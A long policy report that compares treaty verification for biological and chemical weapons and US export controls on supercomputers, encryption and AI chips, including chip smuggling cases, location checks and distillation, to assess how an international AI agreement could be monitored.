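Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin in bulk, but denied having put them in weapons. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected the following month. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with them. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

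The quantity of growth medium Iraq imported exposed it. No single import was incriminating, since every hospital laboratory buys growth medium. Inspectors could similarly compare a company's purchases of AI chips with its declared work, and a large unexplained surplus would be a reason to investigate further. Even with exceptional access to a defeated country, however, UNSCOM took four years to get from Iraq's first denial to a confession.

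### Why the verification protocol failed

Soviet and Iraqi cheating persuaded many governments that the biological convention needed inspections. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites and investigated suspected violations.

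The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, since a weapons programme could use undeclared sites or clean up before a visit. They also said visits would endanger biodefence secrets and confidential business information. The American drug industry had lobbied hard against routine visits. A company's production strain and the conditions in which it grows can be its most valuable secrets, and a visitor could carry the strain away on a swab. Companies also feared that an inconclusive visit would leave them under public suspicion of making weapons.

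Supporters replied that hosts would have controlled access during the random visits and could have refused sampling. These limits would have reduced the risk to trade secrets, but they also strengthened the American argument that the visits would reveal little.

The chemical industry had taken a different view a decade earlier. Its trade associations helped design the inspections in the chemical convention and took part in trial runs at the industry's plants. They didn't want the public to associate their business with chemical weapons. They also had a commercial reason to support the treaty, because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. Offering countries AI chips in return for accepting inspection would rely on a similar incentive.

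### The working group set up in 2022

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when member states set up a working group to strengthen the convention. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the group covers seven topics, including compliance, transparency and scientific developments. It is also designing two permanent mechanisms, one to review new science and one to promote international cooperation and assistance. The group decides by consensus, so any delegation can veto a decision. Iran and Russia have objected to parts of the draft in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification.

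Delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, by the end of the August session, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates the progress, because all agreement is provisional until states accept the whole document and the remaining text includes some of the hardest disputes. On transfer controls, for example, some delegations still want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful work, while others insist on the right to refuse exports, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

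The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December with five working days to finish the report. António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even if delegates agree, inspectors would not follow soon, because the draft provides for another working group to continue discussing verification.

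### How chemical inspectors choose among thousands of plants

The chemical convention bans making or using any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the chemical appears on the convention's lists. These lists, called schedules, determine what companies must declare and which plants the OPCW may inspect. The schedules rank chemicals roughly by their commercial use and their relevance to chemical warfare (UK government, 2016). Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no civilian use, while industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in very large amounts.

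| Group | Examples | Site must declare above (per year) | OPCW may inspect above (per year) | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, ricin | Almost any production, except small research quantities | Any declared facility | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 49 |
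| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, triethanolamine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 130 |

The UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025) gives the declaration thresholds for Schedule 2, and its *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) gives both the declaration and inspection thresholds for Schedule 3. NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, says the inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds. The OPCW therefore knows about many plants that are too small for it to inspect. An AI regime could similarly require short reports on medium-sized training runs and inspect only the largest.

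Companies report to their own government, which sends the OPCW a declaration every year, as required by the treaty passage quoted in OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Inspectors then visit some of the plants. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, with 210 planned for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The director-general warned that rising travel costs and worsening security might prevent inspectors from completing the 2026 plan. Late payments by member states had already forced the organisation to draw €3 million from its reserves in 2025.

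Almost two-thirds of the inspections in 2025 took place at plants that make no scheduled chemicals. The OPCW visits them because some could switch their versatile equipment to making weapons. But it lists thousands of these plants. If 4,000 were large enough to inspect, 130 visits a year would reach each one about once every 31 years. Such rare visits may deter a company that cares about its reputation, but they would probably not stop a government that had decided to cheat.

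The ban does not depend on the schedules, so it still applies when someone uses a new poison. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died from epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog and not listed in the schedules. The OPCW's director-general replied that using any toxic chemical to kill someone falls under the ban, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. AI rules could similarly use a compute threshold to decide who gets inspected, with a separate ban on dangerous conduct that applies at any scale.

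### Managed access in practice

The chemical convention also offers the most developed example of managed access. On a routine visit, inspectors check that the company's declaration is accurate and the plant's work is consistent with the treaty. For a plant that makes Schedule 3 or unscheduled chemicals, they give five days' notice and usually spend about a day there. They tour the plant and look at records, but have no general right to learn the recipe for a product.

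Sampling poses the greatest threat to trade secrets, because a full chemical analysis could reveal how a company makes its product. The OPCW therefore lets the instrument run in a "blinded" mode, in which the software compares the sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and shows inspectors only the matches. A similar tool for AI might report that a cluster was running a large training job without revealing anything about the data or the model.

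The rules allow more protection during a challenge inspection, which one state requests because it suspects another of cheating. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also ask inspectors to pick a sample of buildings at random. The inspectors then see only part of the site, but the host cannot steer them away from a particular room. If the host withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

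The host of a chemical weapons challenge inspection can delay entry for up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country, while the inspectors watch vehicles leaving the site. This delay is tolerable because a production line is hard to move and nerve agent residues can survive cleaning. The operator of a data centre could delete its logs and send the model weights abroad by cable in much less time, and inspectors watching the gate would not notice. Challenge inspections of AI would therefore need records that were made before the inspectors arrived and that the operator could not alter.

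### The inspection that no state has requested

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a challenge inspection at any place in another member state, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote against it, according to *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*. No state has used this power since the treaty took effect in 1997.

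The United States accused Iran of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention in the treaty's early years but never requested an inspection. In April 2018, the United States joined Britain and France in firing missiles at Syrian sites after a suspected chemical attack. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have used the treaty instead.

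Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. A request is a public accusation, and it may expose the intelligence behind it. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser loses credibility and the accused is cleared, perhaps wrongly. The accused may also respond by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own military sites. The longer governments go without making a request, the more drastic a step the first one becomes.

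The possibility of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, but the OPCW cannot start one itself. In March 2026, after allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan, its director-general told member states that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative". New START avoided this problem by giving each side a yearly quota of inspections that it could use without making an accusation. A quota would probably suit an AI agreement between rivals better than a right that both sides were reluctant to use.

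### Syria and the limits of a declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had removed all the declared chemicals by June 2014. The operation eliminated most of a large arsenal during a civil war.

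But the declaration was incomplete. Inspectors compared it with samples, documents and interviews, and over the years they raised 26 issues that Syria had not resolved. OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) refers to "numerous gaps, discrepancies, and inconsistencies" found over 11 years. Meanwhile the government of Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators have examined seven attacks and describe a pattern of use by the former authorities. The member states suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Assad still did not correct the declaration.

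Inspectors gained real access only after Assad fell in December 2024. The new government invited them in, and by March 2026 they had visited 20 of more than 100 sites that may have been involved. They had also received over 50,000 pages of documents. In August 2025, former weapons experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the inspectors asked the authorities to keep them there. Poor security delayed the visit until January, and by then the cylinders were gone, despite the government's cooperation. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, the inspectors saw parts that might have come from them.

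A search in May 2026 found other undeclared chemical weapons. Syria amended its declaration in June, adding a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first time it had done so for Syrian chemical munitions since 2014, according to a Security Council briefing in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). In November the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, spoke of "important progress" in Syria, Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

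The executive council had restored Syria's voting rights in July, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). SNHR, a Syrian human-rights group, notes that 19 of the 26 issues were still open on 29 June, so Syria had not fully met the condition set in 2021. The council rewarded cooperation before the work was complete. That was probably sensible because Syria's new government had inherited the problem, but it would be a risky precedent for dealing with a government responsible for the violations.

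### Oversight of dual-use research

Treaties deal with weapons programmes, but a dangerous discovery can also come from legitimate science. In 2011 researchers in the Netherlands and Wisconsin revealed that they had modified H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. They wanted to learn whether the virus could start a pandemic. Critics feared an accident, or that someone would copy the work.

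The United States responded in 2012 with a policy on "dual-use research of concern". It covered seven kinds of experiment, such as making a germ resistant to treatment, on 15 dangerous germs and toxins. A university had to identify such projects and agree with the funding agency on a plan to reduce the risks. A broader policy, published in May 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. Until a new policy was ready, his order also paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a germ more harmful in certain ways. Supporters of the order thought the existing system left too much to universities and scientists with a stake in the research. Many virologists said the definition was so vague that it could stop useful work on vaccines and disease surveillance. The deadline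 passed in September 2025 without a replacement, and scientists were still waiting for one at the start of 2026.

This system's main weakness is that its rules are tied to public funding. Companies that pay for their own experiments have largely been free to ignore it, although the 2025 order also called for a plan to cover privately funded work. Copying the system for AI would achieve little, because private companies pay for most frontier models. Its practice of reviewing projects before experiments begin is a more useful example.

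### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers instead of copying it from a living organism. Many suppliers compare each order with a database of dangerous germs and toxins and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy. Thousands of laboratories buy from a much smaller number of suppliers, so screening creates a checkpoint in a field that otherwise has few.

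Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this checkpoint in 2023, with the FBI's approval. They ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, from 38 suppliers, and disguised the orders in simple ways. Thirty-six suppliers sent the DNA. Selling such fragments was legal, and nobody made the virus. The test measured whether suppliers noticed the orders, and did not show that a buyer without expert skills could have turned the fragments into a weapon.

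Screening software also has to be updated as AI advances. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that they had used AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants on a computer. Existing screening software missed many of them. Its developers then updated it, and the new version caught on average 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work.

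In most countries screening is voluntary, so suppliers that screen pay for the checks and may lose impatient customers to rivals that don't. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for all institutions with federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in its draft Biotech Act that December. Early in 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would direct the Department of Commerce to write binding rules for suppliers.

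Buyers could still get around a law by using suppliers in countries without one, or by making short pieces of DNA themselves on a benchtop machine. A customer could also divide an order among several companies, each of which would see only part of it. Firms that rent out AI chips face the same problem when a customer splits a training run between them. In both cases, the suppliers would have to share information about customers to detect the split.

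### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Finished AI models spread more like germs than plutonium because they can be copied. If someone steals a kilogram of plutonium, the owner's stock is a kilogram short, and an accountant can notice. But a thief can grow tonnes of bacteria from a few cells, and copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Careful accounting of stocks therefore protects germs and weights much less than it protects plutonium. Published methods spread even more easily, and governments can't recall them by treaty.

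The equipment is also general-purpose in all three fields, so inspectors who find it still have to work out what its owner intends. Iraq and the Soviet Union both used plausible civilian explanations to hide their intentions.

Biological and chemical controls are a poor guide to monitoring AI training. A biological laboratory can fit into a few ordinary rooms, whereas a frontier training run has needed tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town. Belfield argued in 2024 that international rules could therefore concentrate on the five to ten biggest AI companies. The OPCW has to divide its 200 yearly inspections among thousands of plants, but an AI inspectorate with only ten companies to watch could keep staff at each one permanently.

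Large sites are easy to find, but their purpose may not be obvious. Biopreparat's factories were big enough for satellites to photograph, yet they passed as part of a drug industry. AI training sites could also become harder to find. If better algorithms made it possible to train frontier models on a few racks of chips in an ordinary office building, inspectors would face much the same difficulty that led negotiators to leave inspections out of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

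## How well have export controls tracked dual-use hardware?

Export controls need much less cooperation than inspections, which require the consent of the country being visited, because the supplier's government decides which goods may leave and who may buy them. The United States has restricted exports of computers since the Cold War and of AI chips since 2022. Its controls have made it slower and more expensive for China to obtain advanced hardware, but officials have repeatedly lost track of the hardware.

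### From control list to end-use check

An American exporter starts with the Commerce Control List. PolicyRisk explains that each item has a classification number that shows why the government controls it and which destinations require a licence. For computers and chips, the entry includes a technical threshold, usually a measure of speed. The exporter then checks the buyer against government lists of barred companies, the best known being the Entity List. If no exception covers the sale, the exporter applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, and names the end user and the intended use. A foreign company that resells a controlled chip to China also needs a US licence.

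The application is a declaration that officials can verify by visiting the buyer, either before approving the sale or afterwards to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 after shipment. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 17 for every check. The checks covered every kind of controlled goods, not just chips.

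### Supercomputers and the rising threshold

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through a committee called CoCom, whose members could block one another's sales. It dissolved in 1994. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, each member decides for itself and may sell what another has refused to sell. BIS still reports gaps between American and allied controls, particularly on chip-making equipment.

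In the 1990s, US export rules measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how the limits rose. The figures below from 1995 onward are for a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
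| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilian users |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that had required a licence in 1992. The last increase was reportedly a response to Intel's new Itanium processor, because a popular type of server with 32 Itaniums would reach 190,000 MTOPS.

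Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), repeatedly criticised the reasons for these increases. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1995 decision relied on a Stanford study that lacked evidence for its claim that these computers could no longer be controlled. The study also did not examine what countries of concern could do with them. In 2000, GAO could not assess the 1999 increase because the government had never clearly defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". According to IT World Canada, GAO concluded that the 2002 increase was "not adequately justified" and relied too heavily on evidence from the computer industry.

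But in 2000 and 2001, the GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies all recommended abandoning the old measure, MTOPS. MTOPS measured the performance of a single machine, and a buyer could link many legal machines into a cluster far above the limit.

Checks on buyers also had problems. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licensing rules, and Russia agreed to move them to a civilian centre only after two years of negotiation. A Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute, which returned it in 1997. China allowed no checks after delivery until 1998. By then Congress had made such checks compulsory for faster machines, and by January 2002 about 700 checks were overdue. Some of the computers waiting for a check were no longer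 fast enough to need a licence.

### Encryption

Until the end of 1996, the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition. Exporters could usually get approval only for products with short keys, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, few enough for ordinary computers of the time to search. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used about 120 computers to find a 40-bit key in eight days.

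A National Research Council study for Congress recommended in 1996 gradually relaxing the controls without abolishing them, and making 56-bit products easy to export. The government permitted 56-bit exports at the end of that year, but at first only for companies that promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. From January 2000, companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review.

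The encryption rules were harder to enforce than the computer rules because software can cross borders without a shipment. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad over the internet soon after its release in 1991. His supporters later printed its source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. Model weights can also be sent over the internet, but AI chips, like supercomputers, have to be physically carried across a border.

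### Chips designed to fit the rules

On 7 October 2022 the Department of Commerce restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. It used a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits.

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2022 rule applied to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

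Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were about as fast as its banned chips but had slower links. Chinese companies could buy them legally until October 2023, when the department dropped the condition about links. It also added a limit on performance per square millimetre of chip, so that a manufacturer couldn't replace one large chip with several small ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, roughly 15 per cent of the H100's. The H20 has more memory than the H100, however, which makes it well suited to inference. By April 2025, when the US began to require licences for the H20, China had imported almost $18 billion worth.

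Each time, the manufacturer designed hardware to fall just short of the threshold. Developers would probably also stop just short of a compute threshold in a treaty.

### The diffusion rule and sales to China

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. Countries in the middle of its three tiers, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, would have faced a limit on imports of advanced chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) puts the limit at 790 million units of total processing performance per country between 2025 and 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Weaker chips such as the H20 would not have counted towards it. To enforce these limits, American officials would have needed a running total of advanced chips for each country.

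The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. BIS later wrote that the rule would have "suffocated the global AI industry" and alienated allies. The decision created an unintended gap, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tough policies towards China. The rule had required licences for sales to Chinese companies operating abroad, and the Commerce Department did not say whether that requirement still applied. Orders then surged from South-East Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries are based, but nobody knows how many of the chips went to those subsidiaries.

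Policy on direct sales to China has changed direction several times. The US allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025, but China then restricted imports. In January 2026 BIS began judging licence applications for certain more powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The administration also imposed a 25 per cent tariff on some of these sales, as Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes.

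In the first months of this policy, from December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million advanced chips to China and BIS approved 879,000, according to House committee figures reported in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Tencent was to receive 150,000 of the approved chips and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon lists both as having links to the Chinese military. The committee's records don't show how many chips arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped".

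Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explanation, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the annual defence bill within days. The House's final version includes three export-control bills. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban for at least 18 months sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is one generation newer than the H200.

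### How many chips did smugglers move?

CNAS (2023) forecast that smugglers could get thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year into China if they tried. Later estimates are much higher. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate, a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch's researchers estimated the number in two ways, from chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from chips reaching customers in China, since every smuggled chip has to do both.

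On the supply side, they added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. Their central assumption, by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, was that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. This method gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

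For the demand-side estimate, the researchers multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sold. Reselling these chips is legal there, so dealers advertise openly and journalists had interviewed some of them. The researchers estimated that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After they allowed for buyers who imported chips without a dealer, their estimate was 700,000 chips.

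The two results are close, but both have wide ranges. If 10 per cent of smuggling were discovered instead of 80 per cent, the same known cases would imply a total eight times as large. The known cases are also few, and two of them, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the total that Epoch counted.

The Megaspeed figure comes from simple subtraction, like an IAEA calculation of missing plutonium. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites, which left about 50,000 unaccounted for. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of them went to China.

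Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap of more than $3 billion, though the trade data can't prove it.

### Dummy servers

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro and two other men with conspiring to divert servers to China. They allege that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and falsely declared itself the end user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, at least $510 million worth went there in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

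The manufacturer's compliance team did carry out checks, but the defendants allegedly prepared for them by filling warehouses with thousands of non-working dummy servers. They later reused some of the dummies for a Department of Commerce inspection. Surveillance cameras filmed one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto the dummies. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told the House science committee in written testimony that smugglers with notice of an inspection had similarly copied serial numbers from servers already in China onto other machines.

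On 8 December prosecutors added a third defendant to the charges against two of the men, and for the first time officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling. They allege that the group diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, some with ties to the Chinese military (Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). No court has yet tested these allegations, and the charges do not accuse Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that diversion was hard to control because it probably involved the company's "customer's customer's customer".

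Other cases suggest that smuggling involved more than one network. Four defendants in Florida face charges over exports of Nvidia chips that allegedly ran from September 2023 to November 2025, according to the Justice Department. Within two weeks of the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors charged three more people with planning to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia said the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no chips from Nvidia (CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*).

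Very few officials are available to look for such schemes. Export control officers at American embassies and consulates carry out about 88 per cent of end-use checks. In the early 2020s there were only about a dozen, including one who covered all of South-East Asia and Australia. If there were still 12 in fiscal year 2025, they would have averaged about 135 checks each, of goods ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts. BIS has asked for 40 more officers abroad in its 2027 budget, according to Mondaq.

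Opinions differ on whether enforcement is improving. BIS reports that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. In a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren objected that BIS had made no additions to the Entity List since October 2025, compared with 465 in 2023. Smugglers can set up a new shell company in days, so the list soon becomes much less useful if BIS doesn't update it.

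### Locating a chip by the speed of its reply

Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations, while only three include export controls on AI chips. Such a registry would need some way to confirm its entries. A chip that could prove its own location would be harder to replace with a dummy.

In the most discussed method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and each has to go there and back, so

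greatest possible distance ≈ 100 km × reply time in milliseconds.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, Malaysia, just across the water from a trusted server in Singapore. If a chip replies to the server within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 km away, because the signal can't travel faster than light. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

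A reply that takes 25 milliseconds narrows down the chip's location much less, because the chip could be up to 2,500 km away. It might be in Hainan, or in Johor on a congested network. Network delays and the time the chip needs to sign the message make the chip seem further away than it is, but the reply cannot arrive faster than the signal can travel. Inspectors would therefore repeat the test, keep the fastest reply and place servers close to the declared sites.

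Someone might extract the key, and the method also can't show why a chip doesn't respond. The chip might be in China, but it might also be broken, in storage or in a secure facility with no internet connection. An inspector would have to visit to find out, though a list of unresponsive chips would show where to go. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case, which could fool a visitor, could not have responded to a signal.

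Even a correct location does not show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre, which US rules generally permit, and the chips would pass every location check. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would extend export controls to such remote use (Alvarez & Marsal (2026)).

The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills in the defence package, would require that advanced chips be tracked. As drafted, it allows tracking by inspections, statements by the company or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The choice of method matters because the buyer in the Super Micro case was willing to sign false statements.

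The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. It also has a commercial reason for caution, because foreign customers may suspect that a chip that reports its location can do other things. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, and the company denied there were any.

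### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A developer can also distill a rival's model through an ordinary paid account, without having the weights.

Training a model on collected answers takes very little compute. Suppose a developer collects 10 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, or 10^10 tokens, and uses them to train a model with 100 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb for training compute, this would take 6 × 10^11 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which 100 H100s could perform in less than two days. That is below even the lowest monitoring threshold in the draft treaties, 10^22 FLOP. However, the developer needs a capable model of its own to start from, and training that model takes far more compute.

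On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

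Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) describes disagreement about how much it helps. An unnamed American official said the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer. Distillation lets the US government explain China's progress without conceding that the chip controls failed, and Chinese developers would like credit for their own research.

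The company that runs the stronger model is in the best position to detect distillation. It can look for groups of accounts that send huge numbers of similar questions, and it can check who its customers are. An inspector who counted chips or watched a data centre's power supply would see nothing unusual on either side.

### Delay, cost and information

The chip controls did not prevent China from obtaining advanced chips. If Epoch's median estimate is right, smuggled chips supplied about half as much compute as the chips China bought legally and made itself combined.

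Export controls did make the hardware more expensive. Smuggled servers can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and the buyer gets no support if they break. China's own industry could not fill the gap quickly. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 of its main AI chips in 2025, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the supply as scattered among many developers and prone to defects. The United States' roughly ninefold lead in AI compute is consistent with the controls having substantially delayed China, but they don't account for all of it, since American companies also spend far more on data centres and China itself restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chip. Critics, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that the controls will backfire by giving Chinese chip makers a protected market.

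Export controls have worked less well as a source of information. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute unless companies that sell compute have to identify their customers. Licensing does produce some of this information. Without the suppliers' license applications, the House committee could not have published how many chips Tencent and Alibaba were to receive.

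A ban produces no such records, and it can move trade out of officials' sight. In about three months after the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Epoch. An agreement that offered chips in return for monitoring would give buyers a reason to declare what they had, but it would also mean selling powerful chips to a rival and relying on inspectors to find out how the rival used them.

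## Can an outsider check a training run without seeing its secrets?

Suppose a company declares that it used its 50,000 chips over the past three months only to serve customers and train one permitted model. Inspectors could check this if the company handed over its model weights, training data and code. But those are its most valuable secrets, and in an agreement between rival countries the inspectors may work for the other side. Inspectors need evidence that shows whether the declaration is true and reveals little else.

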